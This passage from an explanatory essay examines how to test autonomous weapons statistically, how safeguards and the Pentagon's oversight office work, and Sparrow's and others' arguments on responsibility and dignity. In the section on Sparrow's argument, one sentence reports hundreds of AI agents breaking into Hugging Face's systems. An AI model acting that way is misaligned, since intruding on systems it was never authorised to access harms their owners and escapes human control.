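| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | About 4,700 |
| Below 1 in 2,500 | 7,500 | About 11,900 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | About 47,000 |

The classifier in the village would need a false positive rate of one in 2,500 for 98 percent of the people it flagged to be combatants.

These trials count only wrongful shots. Testers need separate trials with mock attackers to learn how often the gun fails to fire when it should. They also need to know how many people will come near the gun. If 200 villagers pass the fence each day, a gun with a failure rate of 1 percent fires at two a day. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, it fires at one about every 50 days.

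A drone that hit its target in all three attempts allowed by the Ukrainian defence ministry's September test could still have a true miss rate as high as 63 percent by the exact equation.

### Fog, repeated trials and software updates

The bound applies only to the conditions the testers sampled. Suppose fog covers the fence one night in ten, and the gun wrongly fires at 20 percent of the people who pass in fog but at nobody on clear nights. If the same number of people pass every night, its overall failure rate is 2 percent. Testers who work only on clear nights will record no failures, however long they test.

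Testers could test each condition separately, but the number of trials grows quickly. Three kinds of weather, four kinds of terrain, two seasons and five ways of behaving make 120 combinations. At 300 trials each, the testers would need 36,000 trials without a failure, and these would support only a 1 percent bound on the failure rate for each combination. They could run fewer trials by assuming that a gun that works in fog on grass will also work in fog on sand. Such assumptions are risky, since in Shaya's radar experiment new terrain alone ruined a network's accuracy. An enemy will also look for the combinations that the testers skipped.

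Trials that resemble one another provide less evidence than the same number of varied trials. If a farmer takes a minute to walk past a camera that records 30 images a second, he appears in 1,800 images. But if the software mistakes his hoe for a rifle in one image, it will probably make the same mistake in the next. Testers who count each image as a separate trial will greatly overstate their evidence.

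Statisticians have a rough correction for this. If testers run m trials a night, and r measures how strongly the results from the same night resemble one another (from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely), then n trials are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. Suppose the testers complete 30,000 clean trials by running 300 on each of 100 nights. If r is only 0.1, those trials are worth about 970 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 320. A clean record also gives the testers no way to estimate r, because every result is the same. They have to assume a value, and an optimistic one makes the gun look safer.

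A software update weakens the evidence further, because the gun at the fence now runs software that the trials didn't test. Engineers can run recorded sensor data through the new version overnight and look for changed decisions. This catches many faults, but the recordings can't show what would have happened if the new version had turned the camera elsewhere or shouted a warning earlier.

The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons requires testing after changes to a weapon to check that they haven't degraded critical safety features. It calls for automated tools where feasible and extra tests of any new operating state, such as searching or firing. A change to how the weapon moves between states may require fresh operational tests of the whole system. The directive also requires proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly to correct unwanted behaviour. This is sensible,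 but each correction makes the earlier trials less relevant.

### Perfection, a soldier or a minefield?

For most errors, perfection is too strict a standard, since no soldier or weapon meets it. The directive explicitly rejects it. Minimising failures, as the directive defines it, means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not never engaging targets. The directive gives no number for "acceptable" and leaves minimum thresholds for risk and reliability to a process overseen by the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, a post now held by Emil Michael.

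Under the 2012 version of the directive, testing should "ensure" that weapons function as intended. The 2023 version calls for measures that "provide sufficient confidence", which Scharre (2023) called a softer requirement. The new wording is more accurate, because no finite number of trials can ensure that a weapon will function as intended. But unless someone defines sufficient confidence before testing, an official can look at the results and decide that they are enough.

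Arkin compares robots with soldiers, but nobody knows the rate at which soldiers wrongly shoot people well enough to make a fair comparison. Accident inquiries count some wrongful deaths but not the times a soldier saw a farmer and correctly held fire, and a failure rate requires both numbers. The Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements, which is closer to a failure rate, but that figure reflects the crews and the software together.

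An army could collect better figures by sending the same farmers past the gun and past trained sentries. If the sentries wrongly fire in 2 percent of trials and the gun in 1 percent, testers would need about 2,300 trials of each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Even then, the results might not hold in war. Sentries who know that nobody will kill them may make fewer mistakes than frightened soldiers do, and the gun may also do better in a drill because no enemy is trying to fool it.

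Comparing an armed robot with the weapon it replaces can set an easier standard. An anti-personnel mine explodes under anyone who steps on it, so even a gun that wrongly fires at 2 percent of civilians might be a large improvement over a minefield. The same gun could be much worse than the sentry who would otherwise stand there, so its manufacturer has an obvious reason to compare it with the minefield.

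The fairest comparison is with the best alternative the army could realistically use in the same place. For a base with a cable to its guard room, that is often a remote-controlled gun with a trained operator. The army should compare total harm as well as harm per encounter. A robot might fire half as many wrongful shots per encounter as a sentry but be so cheap that the army replaces each sentry with four robots. If each robot meets as many people as the sentry did, the total number of wrongful shots will double.

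### Four ways to test

Simulation is the cheapest way to run 30,000 trials. A computer can run them overnight and include situations too dangerous to act out, such as a child running towards the gun during an attack. But the rule of three then bounds the failure rate only in the simulation. If the programmers forgot that warm soil can hide a man's outline at dusk, a million trials without a failure won't reveal the mistake. Testers can check the simulator by acting out a few hundred of its scenes on a range. If the gun behaves differently there, its simulated record is poor evidence.

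Range trials test the real gun, with real dust on its lens, but they are slow. At ten minutes each, 30,000 trials would occupy one range for 625 eight-hour working days. The people walking past are also usually soldiers or actors who know what is expected of them, and a military range contains few livestock, buses or frightened families.

In adversarial testing, a team tries to fool the weapon. Marines fooled DARPA's robot by hiding under a cardboard box, exposing a fault that weeks of ordinary trials might have missed. The method does not measure how common faults are, because the team looks for the worst cases. If the team finds no faults, the weapon may be robust, or the team may have lacked imagination.

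Limited fielding puts the weapon where it will be used but restricts what it can do. An army could install the gun at a real fence, require the guard to approve every shot, and record what the software would have done by itself. The test would then include the fog, farmers and goats that the gun would encounter in use. If 100 people passed each day, the gun would have 30,000 encounters in 300 days, though many would involve the same farmers. Someone would also have to find out who each person was, because the software and the guard could agree and both be wrong. Even then, a year without an attack would be little evidence of what the gun would do during one.

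The directive requires parts of all four. Weapons must work in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries" who take countermeasures, and testers must look for unanticipated behaviour and attack the software as hackers would. After fielding, the armed services must watch for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that call for more tests. These rules also apply to semi-autonomous weapons, whichever process the Pentagon uses to buy them. They don't specify a number of trials, so a service could comply by running 300 trials or 30,000.

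### Limits built into the weapon

Engineers can also reduce the harm from undetected errors, most simply by limiting the hours when the gun can fire by itself. Suppose it wrongly fires at 1 percent of the people who pass it, and 200 people pass each day but only two of them between one and four in the morning. If the gun can fire by itself only during those three hours, the expected number of wrongful shots falls from two a day to one every 50 days, without any improvement in the software.

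| Safeguard | What it can prevent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Area limit | Attacks outside the permitted zone | Civilians inside it; errors in the weapon's own position |
| Time limit | Attacks after the situation has changed | Errors before the time runs out |
| Target-type limit | Attacks on people by a weapon meant for vehicles | Buses, and people in or near a real target |
| Holding fire when the link fails | Attacks that nobody can stop | Errors while the link works |
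| Abort command | Errors that somebody notices in time | Errors nobody sees, and the last seconds before impact |
| Self-neutralisation | Live explosives left on the ground | Fuses that fail |

If a weapon can't complete an engagement within the commander's limits, the directive requires it to stop or request operator input. A drone that has lost its radio link can't contact the operator, so it has to stop. This safeguard works against one of the main reasons for autonomy, because an enemy could use a jammer to stop every such drone. Engineers can compromise by allowing terminal guidance after the link is lost, but no search for new targets.

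Physical safeguards, such as a mechanical stop on a gun's mount, are often more dependable than software because they work even if the weapon misidentifies what its sensors detect. A mechanical stop can't confine a flying drone to an area, so that limit depends on accurate position data. An enemy who sends the drone false satellite signals can shift the whole area.

Safeguards also need their own tests. The Israeli M85, a small bomb that artillery shells scatter in large numbers, has a self-destruct fuse so that it won't lie unexploded on the ground like a mine. Tests had suggested that about 1 percent would fail to explode. Researchers who examined strike sites in southern Lebanon after the 2006 war estimated that about 10 percent had failed. Soft ground, old ammunition and rough handling make conditions in war different from those on a test range.

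### A sheared pin and stalled boats

In October 2007 a twin-barrelled Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun swung out of its safe arc while firing in an army exercise at Lohatla, South Africa, killing nine soldiers and wounding 14. The press at first suspected the gun's computer. In early 2008 the defence minister announced that the official inquiry blamed a mechanical failure. A small spring pin had sheared in the mechanism that switches the gun between hand and motor drive.

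The accident therefore has little bearing on whether software can recognise targets, though people often cite it as an early killing by a robot. It is better evidence that a clean record has limits. Armies had used guns of this family for decades, but parts wear out, so trials of a new gun are weak evidence about an old one. Inspections might have found the worn part. A stop strong enough to keep the barrels inside the safe arc would probably have saved the soldiers whichever part had broken.

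More recent failures have involved software. In July 2025, an uncrewed boat stalled during a US Navy test off California, and another rammed it and vaulted over its deck, Reuters reported that August. In an earlier test, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. He survived. Reuters attributed the accidents to software failures and human error.

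In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal described several failures of products made by Anduril, an American arms company. During a navy exercise that May, more than a dozen drone boats using its software shut down and drifted among other vessels, and sailors warned that lives were at risk. Stopping after a fault is usually a good safeguard, but a stopped boat becomes an obstacle to others. A test of an Anduril drone interceptor started a 22-acre fire in Oregon. In Ukraine, according to the newspaper, soldiers stopped using the company's Altius attack drones in 2024 because they crashed or missed their targets.

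Anduril replied that it tests constantly, expects to fail often and uses the failures to improve its products. This is a good answer for the boats and the fire. A testing programme in which nothing fails is probably too easy, and the navy is better off discovering that its boats stall near California than near Taiwan. The answer is weaker for the Altius, which failed while soldiers were using it, after whatever tests it had passed.

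Anduril's method also has a statistical drawback. If engineers test a boat 1,000 times and change the software after each of 20 failures, they will probably end up with a much better boat. But if the last change came after trial 950, only 50 clean trials apply to the version they are selling, which supports a claim that its failure rate is below 6 percent. An army that has paid for testing to find faults may therefore have to pay for more testing to prove reliability.

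### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

Congress created the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, partly because of failed tests of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross recalled this in a letter to Hegseth released through the U.S. Senate (2026). The Pentagon cancelled the gun in 1985 after further tests showed that it wasn't effective enough. The office reports directly to the defence secretary and Congress. Under the 2023 directive, it also oversees the standards for operational tests of autonomous weapons and judges whether the weapons on its list have met them.

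In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. He said a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). According to the letter from Warren and Norcross, authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30. The number of weapons programs the office oversees fell from 265 to 173. That leaves almost six programs per civilian post, up from about two.

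A year later, Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reported in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. Staff said they now handled more programs, some outside their expertise, and that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. The end of a support contract had also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. This is credible evidence of higher risk, but it comes largely from the people whose office lost most of its staff, and GAO didn't trace any faulty weapon to the cuts.

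The reductions matter most for weapons that the Pentagon buys by faster routes. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reports that in February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 projects on one such route, the middle tier of acquisition. Staff told GAO that the armed services could use this route to avoid some operational tests. The directive still requires the services to test autonomous weapons bought this way, but no independent office checks the testing for most of these projects.

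Outsiders can check even less, because by the end of July 2026 the office had removed its unclassified annual reports from its public website. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) gives the official explanation, that foreign adversaries could use AI to assemble detailed profiles of American weaknesses. That danger is plausible for new reports, but it is a poor reason to hide old ones, which any foreign intelligence service could have copied years ago. Without the reports, voters can't see how many trials a weapon passed or in what weather.

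### The memo on counter-drone weapons

On 28 September 2026 Hegseth ordered faster approval of counter-drone systems, after a surge of unauthorised drones over American bases. These systems range from passive sensors and jammers to guns, so the order isn't a general policy for armed robots. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials must now treat delay as an operational risk.

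Lawyers should generally finish a weapon's legal review within ten days of receiving the necessary information. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk, according to a Pentagon announcement that The St. Kitts Nevis Observer carried as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. The announcement also says the memo doesn't authorise anyone to break the law or compromise public safety.

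The government news site ExecutiveGov reports that officials must now also use test results from other services and agencies, and should issue interim or conditional approvals where tests indicate a low or manageable risk. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force. If an official doesn't respond within 30 days, the applicant has to notify Hegseth's office.

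Hegseth's corrected counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November, tells officials to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction", according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. The corrections removed references to a deputy general counsel for unmanned systems, including a line about that lawyer helping to coordinate a review before fielding. They also routed completed legal reviews through the task force's own legal adviser. The Pentagon didn't immediately explain the changes, which may be administrative, since the legal reviews remain.

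Parts of the memo make sense. If the army and the navy have each run 150 clean trials of the same gun with the same software in comparable conditions, they have 300 between them, and repeating them would waste time. It is harder to decide what counts as a material change. A gun that passed its review at a desert base might encounter far more harmless aircraft at a base beside a city airport. Its configuration and use would be the same, but its old trials would cover few of the new conditions. A software update raises the same problem, particularly if the people who want the gun also decide whether the update is minor.

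It is also reasonable to count delay as a risk, provided that officials count the risk of error as carefully. Suppose a counter-drone gun has passed 300 clean trials with friendly aircraft, and another 2,700 would take 100 days. During that time the base expects two damaging drone attacks, of which the gun would stop one. If ten friendly aircraft pass each day, a gun put in automatic mode at once could fire on as many as ten of the 1,000 that pass in those 100 days, because 300 clean trials can't rule out a failure rate of 1 percent, though the true number might be zero. An interim approval that requires an operator to authorise each shot would avoid much of both risks, if the operator has time to check. The memo allows officials to attach such a condition, but a commander under pressure from drones may ask them to leave it out.

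### The case for speed and the case against it

One argument for shorter testing is that enemies change their jammers, decoys and tactics, so a drone that spends two years in tests may be prepared for methods the enemy no longer uses. Another is that soldiers die while they wait for weapons that would have protected them. Both arguments apply best to cheap interceptors over a battlefield, where a miss usually does little harm and the alternative may be no defence at all.

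Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) made the opposite case to Hegseth in June, a week after the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise its directive. He feared that compressed tests would lead to attacks on American troops and on civilians in allied countries. He added that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into such an attack to get the host country to expel American forces. This danger is hard to estimate, but it is a reason to test for deception before sending a weapon to an ally, since trials with cooperative targets wouldn't reveal it, however many were run.

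Project Agincourt, Hegseth's programme for expanding autonomous warfare, relies on a different kind of evidence. In a letter of 19 October, its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote that "Competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale". They also promised not to declare systems "ready on paper", according to the government technology site MeriTalk. The letter gives no date for starting operational testing. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* identifies a joint task force as the body to watch for operational testing, training and deployment. If one organisation does all three, the people waiting to use a weapon will also judge whether it is ready.

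Combat tests a weapon in real fog, against real jamming and a real enemy, but it is much better at showing whether the weapon hits its targets than whom else it hits. Commanders want to know how many trucks their drones destroyed, and can often check on video. If a drone mistakes a family's lorry for a military truck behind enemy lines, its unit may record a success. In exercises, observers can count every error, but there are seldom any civilians on the road. Project Agincourt could get useful failure rates from both combat and exercises if it hired independent investigators to examine a random sample of strikes and added remote-controlled civilian vehicles to its exercises.

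## Is it wrong to leave killing to a machine, and who answers for its mistakes?

Someone can usually answer for an armed robot's mistake, because people decide where to send it and what it may shoot at. But those people may have done nothing that a court could punish. Critics also object that a machine can't respect the person it kills, act for a moral reason or show mercy. These objections don't depend on how often the machine errs, so they would stand even if Arkin is right that robots could behave better than soldiers. They are serious reasons against letting robots hunt people, though none proves that doing so is always wrong. They hardly apply to a gun that shoots down missiles.

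### Sparrow's argument about responsibility

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known argument in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The AI knows this and kills them deliberately, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asked whom a court should try when the pilot is an AI.

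1. An army can fight justly only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers can't, unless they were negligent. They may have warned the army that the machine sometimes attacks the wrong targets. If it learns from experience, it may also make choices they could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
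3. The commander can't either. An officer who orders artillery fire answers for stray shells, but shells don't choose their targets. The more the machine really chooses for itself, the less the officer controls what it does.
4. The machine can't, because nobody can punish it. An army could destroy it, but that would be a punishment only if the machine could suffer in a way that moved people to pity. A machine like that would be a moral person, and sending it to war in a soldier's place would only replace one victim with another.
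5. Nobody can fairly answer for the killings, so it is wrong to use the machine.

Sparrow defends the first step on several grounds. He thinks that killing enemies without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin. He also argues that relatives of the dead are entitled to know who killed them and why, and that courts can't prosecute war crimes without a culprit. He accepts that some accidents in war are nobody's fault, but objects to weapons that typically leave nobody to blame.

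An army could declare that the commander is responsible, and Sparrow considers this the only practical solution. But the army would then sometimes punish an officer for something he couldn't control. Sparrow therefore concludes that such weapons are unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

Sparrow's argument applies to fewer weapons than his paper's title suggests. He wrote that fire-and-forget weapons raise no new moral questions. He had in mind machines that form and revise their own goals, which neither the Harpy nor the perimeter gun does. Agents built on large AI models may come closer. When hundreds of these agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, it was hard to treat the break-in as any one person's choice. Philosophers disagree about whether such agents have goals of their own in Sparrow's sense.

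He also doubted that human approval would solve the problem for long. A pilot who fires at an icon on a screen relies on the software that classified it, so it may be unfair to blame the pilot if the software is wrong. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 was in much the same position.

### A robot kills a shepherd

Suppose an army uses an armed robot to patrol a mountain depot at night. A captain sets it to fire without human approval on armed people within a kilometre of the fence. A shepherd looking for a lost sheep walks into that zone with a crook over his shoulder. The software classifies the crook as a rifle, and the robot kills him.

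By Sparrow's argument, the shepherd's family may find nobody to blame. The engineers had told the army that the software sometimes mistakes tools for weapons. The captain followed the approved procedure and had never heard of shepherds coming so close. Yet Sparrow's own comparison with artillery suggests that the captain should answer for the death. The robot has no goals of its own. It mistook the shepherd's crook for a weapon, and the captain accepted the risk of such errors when he switched on automatic fire. He didn't choose the shepherd as a target, just as a gunner doesn't choose whom a stray shell hits.

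*Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, treats today's autonomous weapons as tools and says that the operator who chose to use one is a better candidate for blame than the weapon itself. It concedes that blaming the operator may seem unfair when the weapon acts unpredictably.

Simpson and Müller go further and deny that the gap exists even for Sparrow's more advanced machines. Sparrow had compared these machines to child soldiers, who can make decisions but can't fully answer for those decisions. Simpson and Müller reply that Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, and the adults who helped him clearly answer for killings by the children whom the group abducted and armed in Uganda and neighbouring countries. Anyone who gives a dangerous task to someone who isn't competent to perform it is negligent and answers for the result. A driving instructor who lets a learner drive alone,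 for example, can't defend himself by saying that the learner was driving.

This reply is convincing where the people in charge could foresee the danger, but weaker if a robot passed every reasonable test and then did something nobody had imagined. The United Nations' expert group on autonomous weapons has discussed conditions that would make such surprises less likely. JURIST quotes a summary from April 2026 in which the group's chair calls on states to keep these weapons under a responsible chain of command, make sure people can anticipate their effects, and prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission. A captain whose robot met those conditions would be in roughly the same position as the officer who orders artillery fire.

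The comparison with landmines is less helpful to defenders of armed robots. When a mine kills the shepherd, nobody decided to kill him either. But Sparrow agrees and counts this among the reasons mines are wrong, so the comparison answers his argument only for someone who thinks it is acceptable for armies to use mines.

### When nobody is to blame

Simpson and Müller accept that some of a robot's killings would be nobody's fault, and they compare these to deaths in a bridge collapse. Officials decide how strong the bridge must be, engineers build it to that standard, and drivers obey the weight limit. If a once-in-300-years flood then destroys it, the deaths are tragic but nobody is to blame, because the money needed to make every bridge withstand such a flood could do more good elsewhere. Simpson and Müller would regulate armed robots in the same way, by requiring a set level of reliability.

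| Who | At fault for the shepherd's death if | Probably not at fault if |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | They built the robot below the required standard or hid its errors | They met the standard and disclosed the error rate |
| Officials | They set no standard, or one that was too low | They set a demanding standard and enforced it |
| Captain | He used the robot outside its approved conditions, for instance on known grazing land | He kept to those conditions and had no warning |

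One death doesn't show which column applies. Suppose the standard allows one wrongful shot in 10,000 encounters, and this robot had met 500 harmless people before it killed the shepherd. A robot that exactly met the standard would have about a 5 percent chance of wrongly shooting at least one person in that many encounters. The death is a reason to suspect the robot, but investigators would need the records of every robot of that model to judge whether it meets the standard. Simpson and Müller similarly argue that one patient's hallucinations after taking a malaria drug can't show whether the drug is as safe as it should be.

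They also ask whether it's fair to expose the shepherd to this risk at all, since he never agreed to it and the robot mainly protects the army's soldiers. To answer, they adapt an example from the philosopher James Lenman. Twenty million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, and a government can choose among several policies.

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
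| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 | 40 |
| Equal reduction | 1 in 1 million | 20 |
| Sacrifice of a minority | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for 1 million | 11 |
| Unequal reduction | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Sacrificing the minority results in fewer deaths than the equal reduction, but it makes a million people five times less safe for the sake of the rest. The unequal reduction makes everyone safer, though some gain more than others. Simpson and Müller argue that armed robots can be like the unequal reduction, because the army's soldiers no longer risk their lives and civilians on the other side face less risk than they would from human troops. Their two conditions are that the robots must endanger those civilians less than an all-human force would, and that the risk must be as low as the technology allows.

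The first condition is stricter than it looks, because the average risk can fall while a minority's risk rises. Suppose 100,000 civilians live around the depot, 1,000 of them shepherds, and human patrols would wrongly kill ten people a year, chosen roughly at random. Robots would wrongly kill only five, but all five would be shepherds with crooks, so each shepherd's annual risk would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 200. The shepherds could reasonably object, and an army that published only the total number of deaths would conceal this increase.

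### Accepting the blame in advance

If no one deserves the blame for an autonomous weapon's mistakes, an army could ask someone to accept it beforehand. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person who takes a prestigious office could agree to answer for whatever the weapon does, even if they have no other connection to its actions. A captain who had signed such an agreement would have little reason to call the punishment unfair.

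The agreement would give the shepherd's family someone to hold responsible, and it would make the officer cautious, provided that he could refuse a robot he didn't trust. Without that power, he would only be a voluntary scapegoat. The family might also feel cheated if the army punished a man who had only signed a paper while the officials who approved a bad robot kept their jobs.

In a 2013 United Nations report, Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, listed further options. They included assigning responsibility before each use, splitting it among several people, and relying more on the responsibility of states. He was doubtful about leaving victims to sue the manufacturer, since a shepherd's widow would have to sue in a foreign country and probably couldn't afford it. His most practical suggestion was for armies to install recorders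 in the robots and review the footage of every killing, whoever the victim was. Investigators could then at least see what the robot's sensors detected and which settings the captain had chosen.

### What a court would have to prove

Under the rule of command responsibility, a military commander can be guilty of crimes his subordinates commit. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, requires prosecutors to prove four things.

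1. The commander had effective command and control over the forces concerned.
2. Those forces committed a crime under the statute, partly because he failed to control them properly.
3. He knew that they were committing or about to commit such crimes, or should have known in the circumstances.
4. He failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within his power to prevent or punish the crimes, or to report them to the authorities.

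The case against the captain fails at the second step. War crimes generally require a guilty mind, and the robot doesn't have one, so no subordinate has committed a crime. The rule still applies between people. If the captain deliberately sent the robot to kill shepherds, and his colonel knew and did nothing, the colonel could be guilty.

Prosecutors could instead charge the captain with his own acts. If he used the robot to kill civilians on purpose, he is guilty of a war crime, just as he would be if he had used a rifle. If he was only careless about grazing land, the Rome Statute will probably not cover him, because it usually requires intent and knowledge. His own country may still be able to prosecute him for negligence or breach of duty. If he took every reasonable precaution, he has committed no crime.

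The same can happen with human soldiers. A sentry who honestly and reasonably mistakes a shepherd's crook for a rifle isn't a war criminal. Nobody stood trial after the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988. Almost eight years later, in 1996, the United States agreed to pay the victims' families 61.8 million dollars, without admitting legal liability. States can therefore compensate victims without convicting anyone. Reason's *Killer Robots: Protectors of Human Rights?* reports the law professor Duncan Hollis's argument that states and the people who represent them could answer for unlawful killings by robots, as they should when their armed forces commit war crimes.

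Robots make negligence harder to prove. Heyns questioned whether commanders would understand the programming well enough for a court to hold them criminally liable. A captain can truthfully say that he didn't know about a flaw in a robot's neural network, but this excuse gets weaker with each death. If the robot kills a shepherd because it mistook his crook for a rifle, the captain now knows it can make that mistake, and if he sends it back unchanged, he knowingly exposes the next shepherd to the same danger. His superiors could preserve his excuse by not telling him about earlier deaths, so armies should have to report them to every unit that uses the model.

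### Dignity

Heyns also asked whether it is wrong in itself to let machines decide whom to kill, even if they obeyed the law of war and saved lives overall. His concern extended to enemy soldiers. He argued that a human being has to make the decision to kill and feel the loss of life, because "machines lack morality and mortality". A robot doesn't know that it is ending a life, or what a life is. According to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*, he told the Human Rights Council that war without reflection was "mechanical slaughter".

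In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Heyns (2017) argued that the rights to life and dignity would forbid full autonomy even if autonomous weapons clearly became better than people at choosing targets and could save many lives.

The American philosopher Peter Asaro reached a similar conclusion by arguing from the law. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) separates whether a machine could make these decisions well from whether it ought to make them at all. He thinks that people have a duty not to delegate killing to an automated process, and that each use of lethal force is arbitrary unless a person considers whether it is lawful and morally legitimate. He mainly compares this to a court, where a defendant has a right to question the rules and how they apply to him, and to appeal to human understanding. Asaro would reject a computer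 as judge even if it made fewer mistakes than people do.

Asaro gives an example from war. Under guidelines from the International Committee of the Red Cross, a civilian takes a direct part in hostilities only if his act is likely to cause a certain level of harm, causes it directly, and is meant to support one side against the other. A man who fires at a soldier to stop an unlawful attack on his family doesn't meet the third condition. To recognise this, someone has to understand why he fired. Asaro also doesn't think a human operator is always enough. One who is poorly trained and approves a stream of targets without time to think may be "no better than an automaton".

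The comparison with a court fits policing much better than war. A suspect whom the police have warned can affect their decision by surrendering, but a soldier asleep in a trench has no chance to affect the decision to shell him. Heyns made the objection especially strongly for policing. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems a threat to human dignity* (2018) quotes his view that using unmanned systems to deliver force in law enforcement violates the targeted people's right to dignity.

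In war, the main reply is that accepted weapons are no more respectful than autonomous ones. A shell doesn't understand life, and its crew may never see the people it kills. Sparrow revised his position in *Robots and respect* (2016). He conceded that the case for autonomous targeting was stronger in some restricted settings than critics admitted, but still objected that autonomous weapons fail to respect enemy soldiers. The American philosophers Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves responded in a paper with the same main title, *Robots and Respect* (2016), calling the difference between autonomous and accepted weapons illusory.

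Defenders of the dignity argument can answer that a gunner at least decided to fire on that trench. This difference is real but small, because the captain also decided to have armed people near the depot shot. The difference grows as the captain's decision covers more time, more ground and more kinds of people. An officer who sends a drone to search a province for a month has decided almost nothing about any particular person it kills.

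The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) adds that the wrong may be invisible. If an aircraft can fly with or without a remote operator, only the person who chose the mode knows whether the killing violated the victim's dignity. This makes a rule based on dignity hard to enforce, but the article admits that it doesn't refute the objection, since a peeping Tom wrongs his victim even if nobody catches him.

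Another reply appeals to the victims' preferences. If soldiers would wrongly kill two villagers in a thousand and robots only one, most villagers would presumably choose the robots. Their choice matters a great deal, but the robots could still wrong them. A defendant might prefer a coin toss to a judge who convicts nearly everyone, but the coin toss still wouldn't be a fair trial. This comparison doesn't hold if the army's only alternative to the robots is artillery, because then the villagers can't choose careful human judgement, which is the equivalent of a fair trial.

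*Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons Put Human Dignity First* favours making dignity the main argument for a ban because better technology can answer complaints about accuracy but not this one. That is also a weakness, since no evidence could persuade someone who doesn't already share the intuition that killing by machine violates dignity. *Non conscious on conscious violence* argues that killing by a system without consciousness need not violate it. The most sensible assessment is Sharkey's (2018) *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, which finds that autonomous weapons can offend against dignity in several ways but aren't unique in this, and advises their opponents not to rely on dignity alone.

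### Acting for the right reasons

In 2015 Purves, Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, who proposed the principle of unnecessary risk, published two arguments against autonomous weapons. The first is that nobody can reduce moral judgement to a set of rules, so engineers can't program it into a machine. The second is meant to hold even if a machine always made the right choice. They imagine a racist who longs to kill people of a certain ethnicity and enlists when his country enters a just war against an enemy of that ethnicity. He kills only lawful targets, as a better soldier would, but it still seems wrong to send him. If so, it matters why a soldier kills as well as whom he kills, and a machine doesn't kill for any moral reason.

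The first argument was stronger when people pictured robots following lists of instructions. Engineers now train software on examples, and a large AI model can discuss a moral problem that nobody wrote rules for. It is unclear whether this amounts to judgement. Some tasks also require very little judgement. For example, a weapon that attacks only missiles over open sea doesn't need to detect whether a frightened man wants to surrender.

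The example of the racist also has a weakness, because he has terrible reasons for killing and the robot has none. A soldier who feels nothing about the people he shoots is a closer parallel, and armies have always used some men like that. Many people would find such a soldier disturbing but wouldn't think that a just army must send him home during an invasion.

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects both this argument and Sparrow's. It treats the robot as something like an institution in physical form, which carries out decisions that many people have already made. On this view, the reasons for a killing are those people's reasons. This is plausible for the depot, where the captain wants to protect the people who work there and the robot carries out that purpose as a missile carries out a pilot's.

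But the captain's reason applies only to attackers, and he had no reason to kill a shepherd looking for a ewe. A sentry who made the same mistake would have had one, because he would have believed that this particular man was about to attack. It is hard to say whether that makes the death less wrong, but the sentry can tell the family what he believed and why, which Sparrow thinks they are owed.

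Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think other considerations can outweigh their objection. If robots saved only a few civilians, their lack of moral reasons might be enough to reject them, but it would be much harder to defend letting thousands die so that soldiers could kill for the right reasons. On Heyns's view, saving more lives can't justify violating dignity. Better robots won't resolve this disagreement, which is the deepest among the critics.

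### Mercy and refusal

Soldiers must refuse clearly unlawful orders, and sometimes they also stop others from committing a crime. On 16 March 1968, American soldiers murdered several hundred villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, intervened where a robot programmed to obey would not have. He landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers, told his crew to shoot the Americans if they attacked, and had the villagers flown out.

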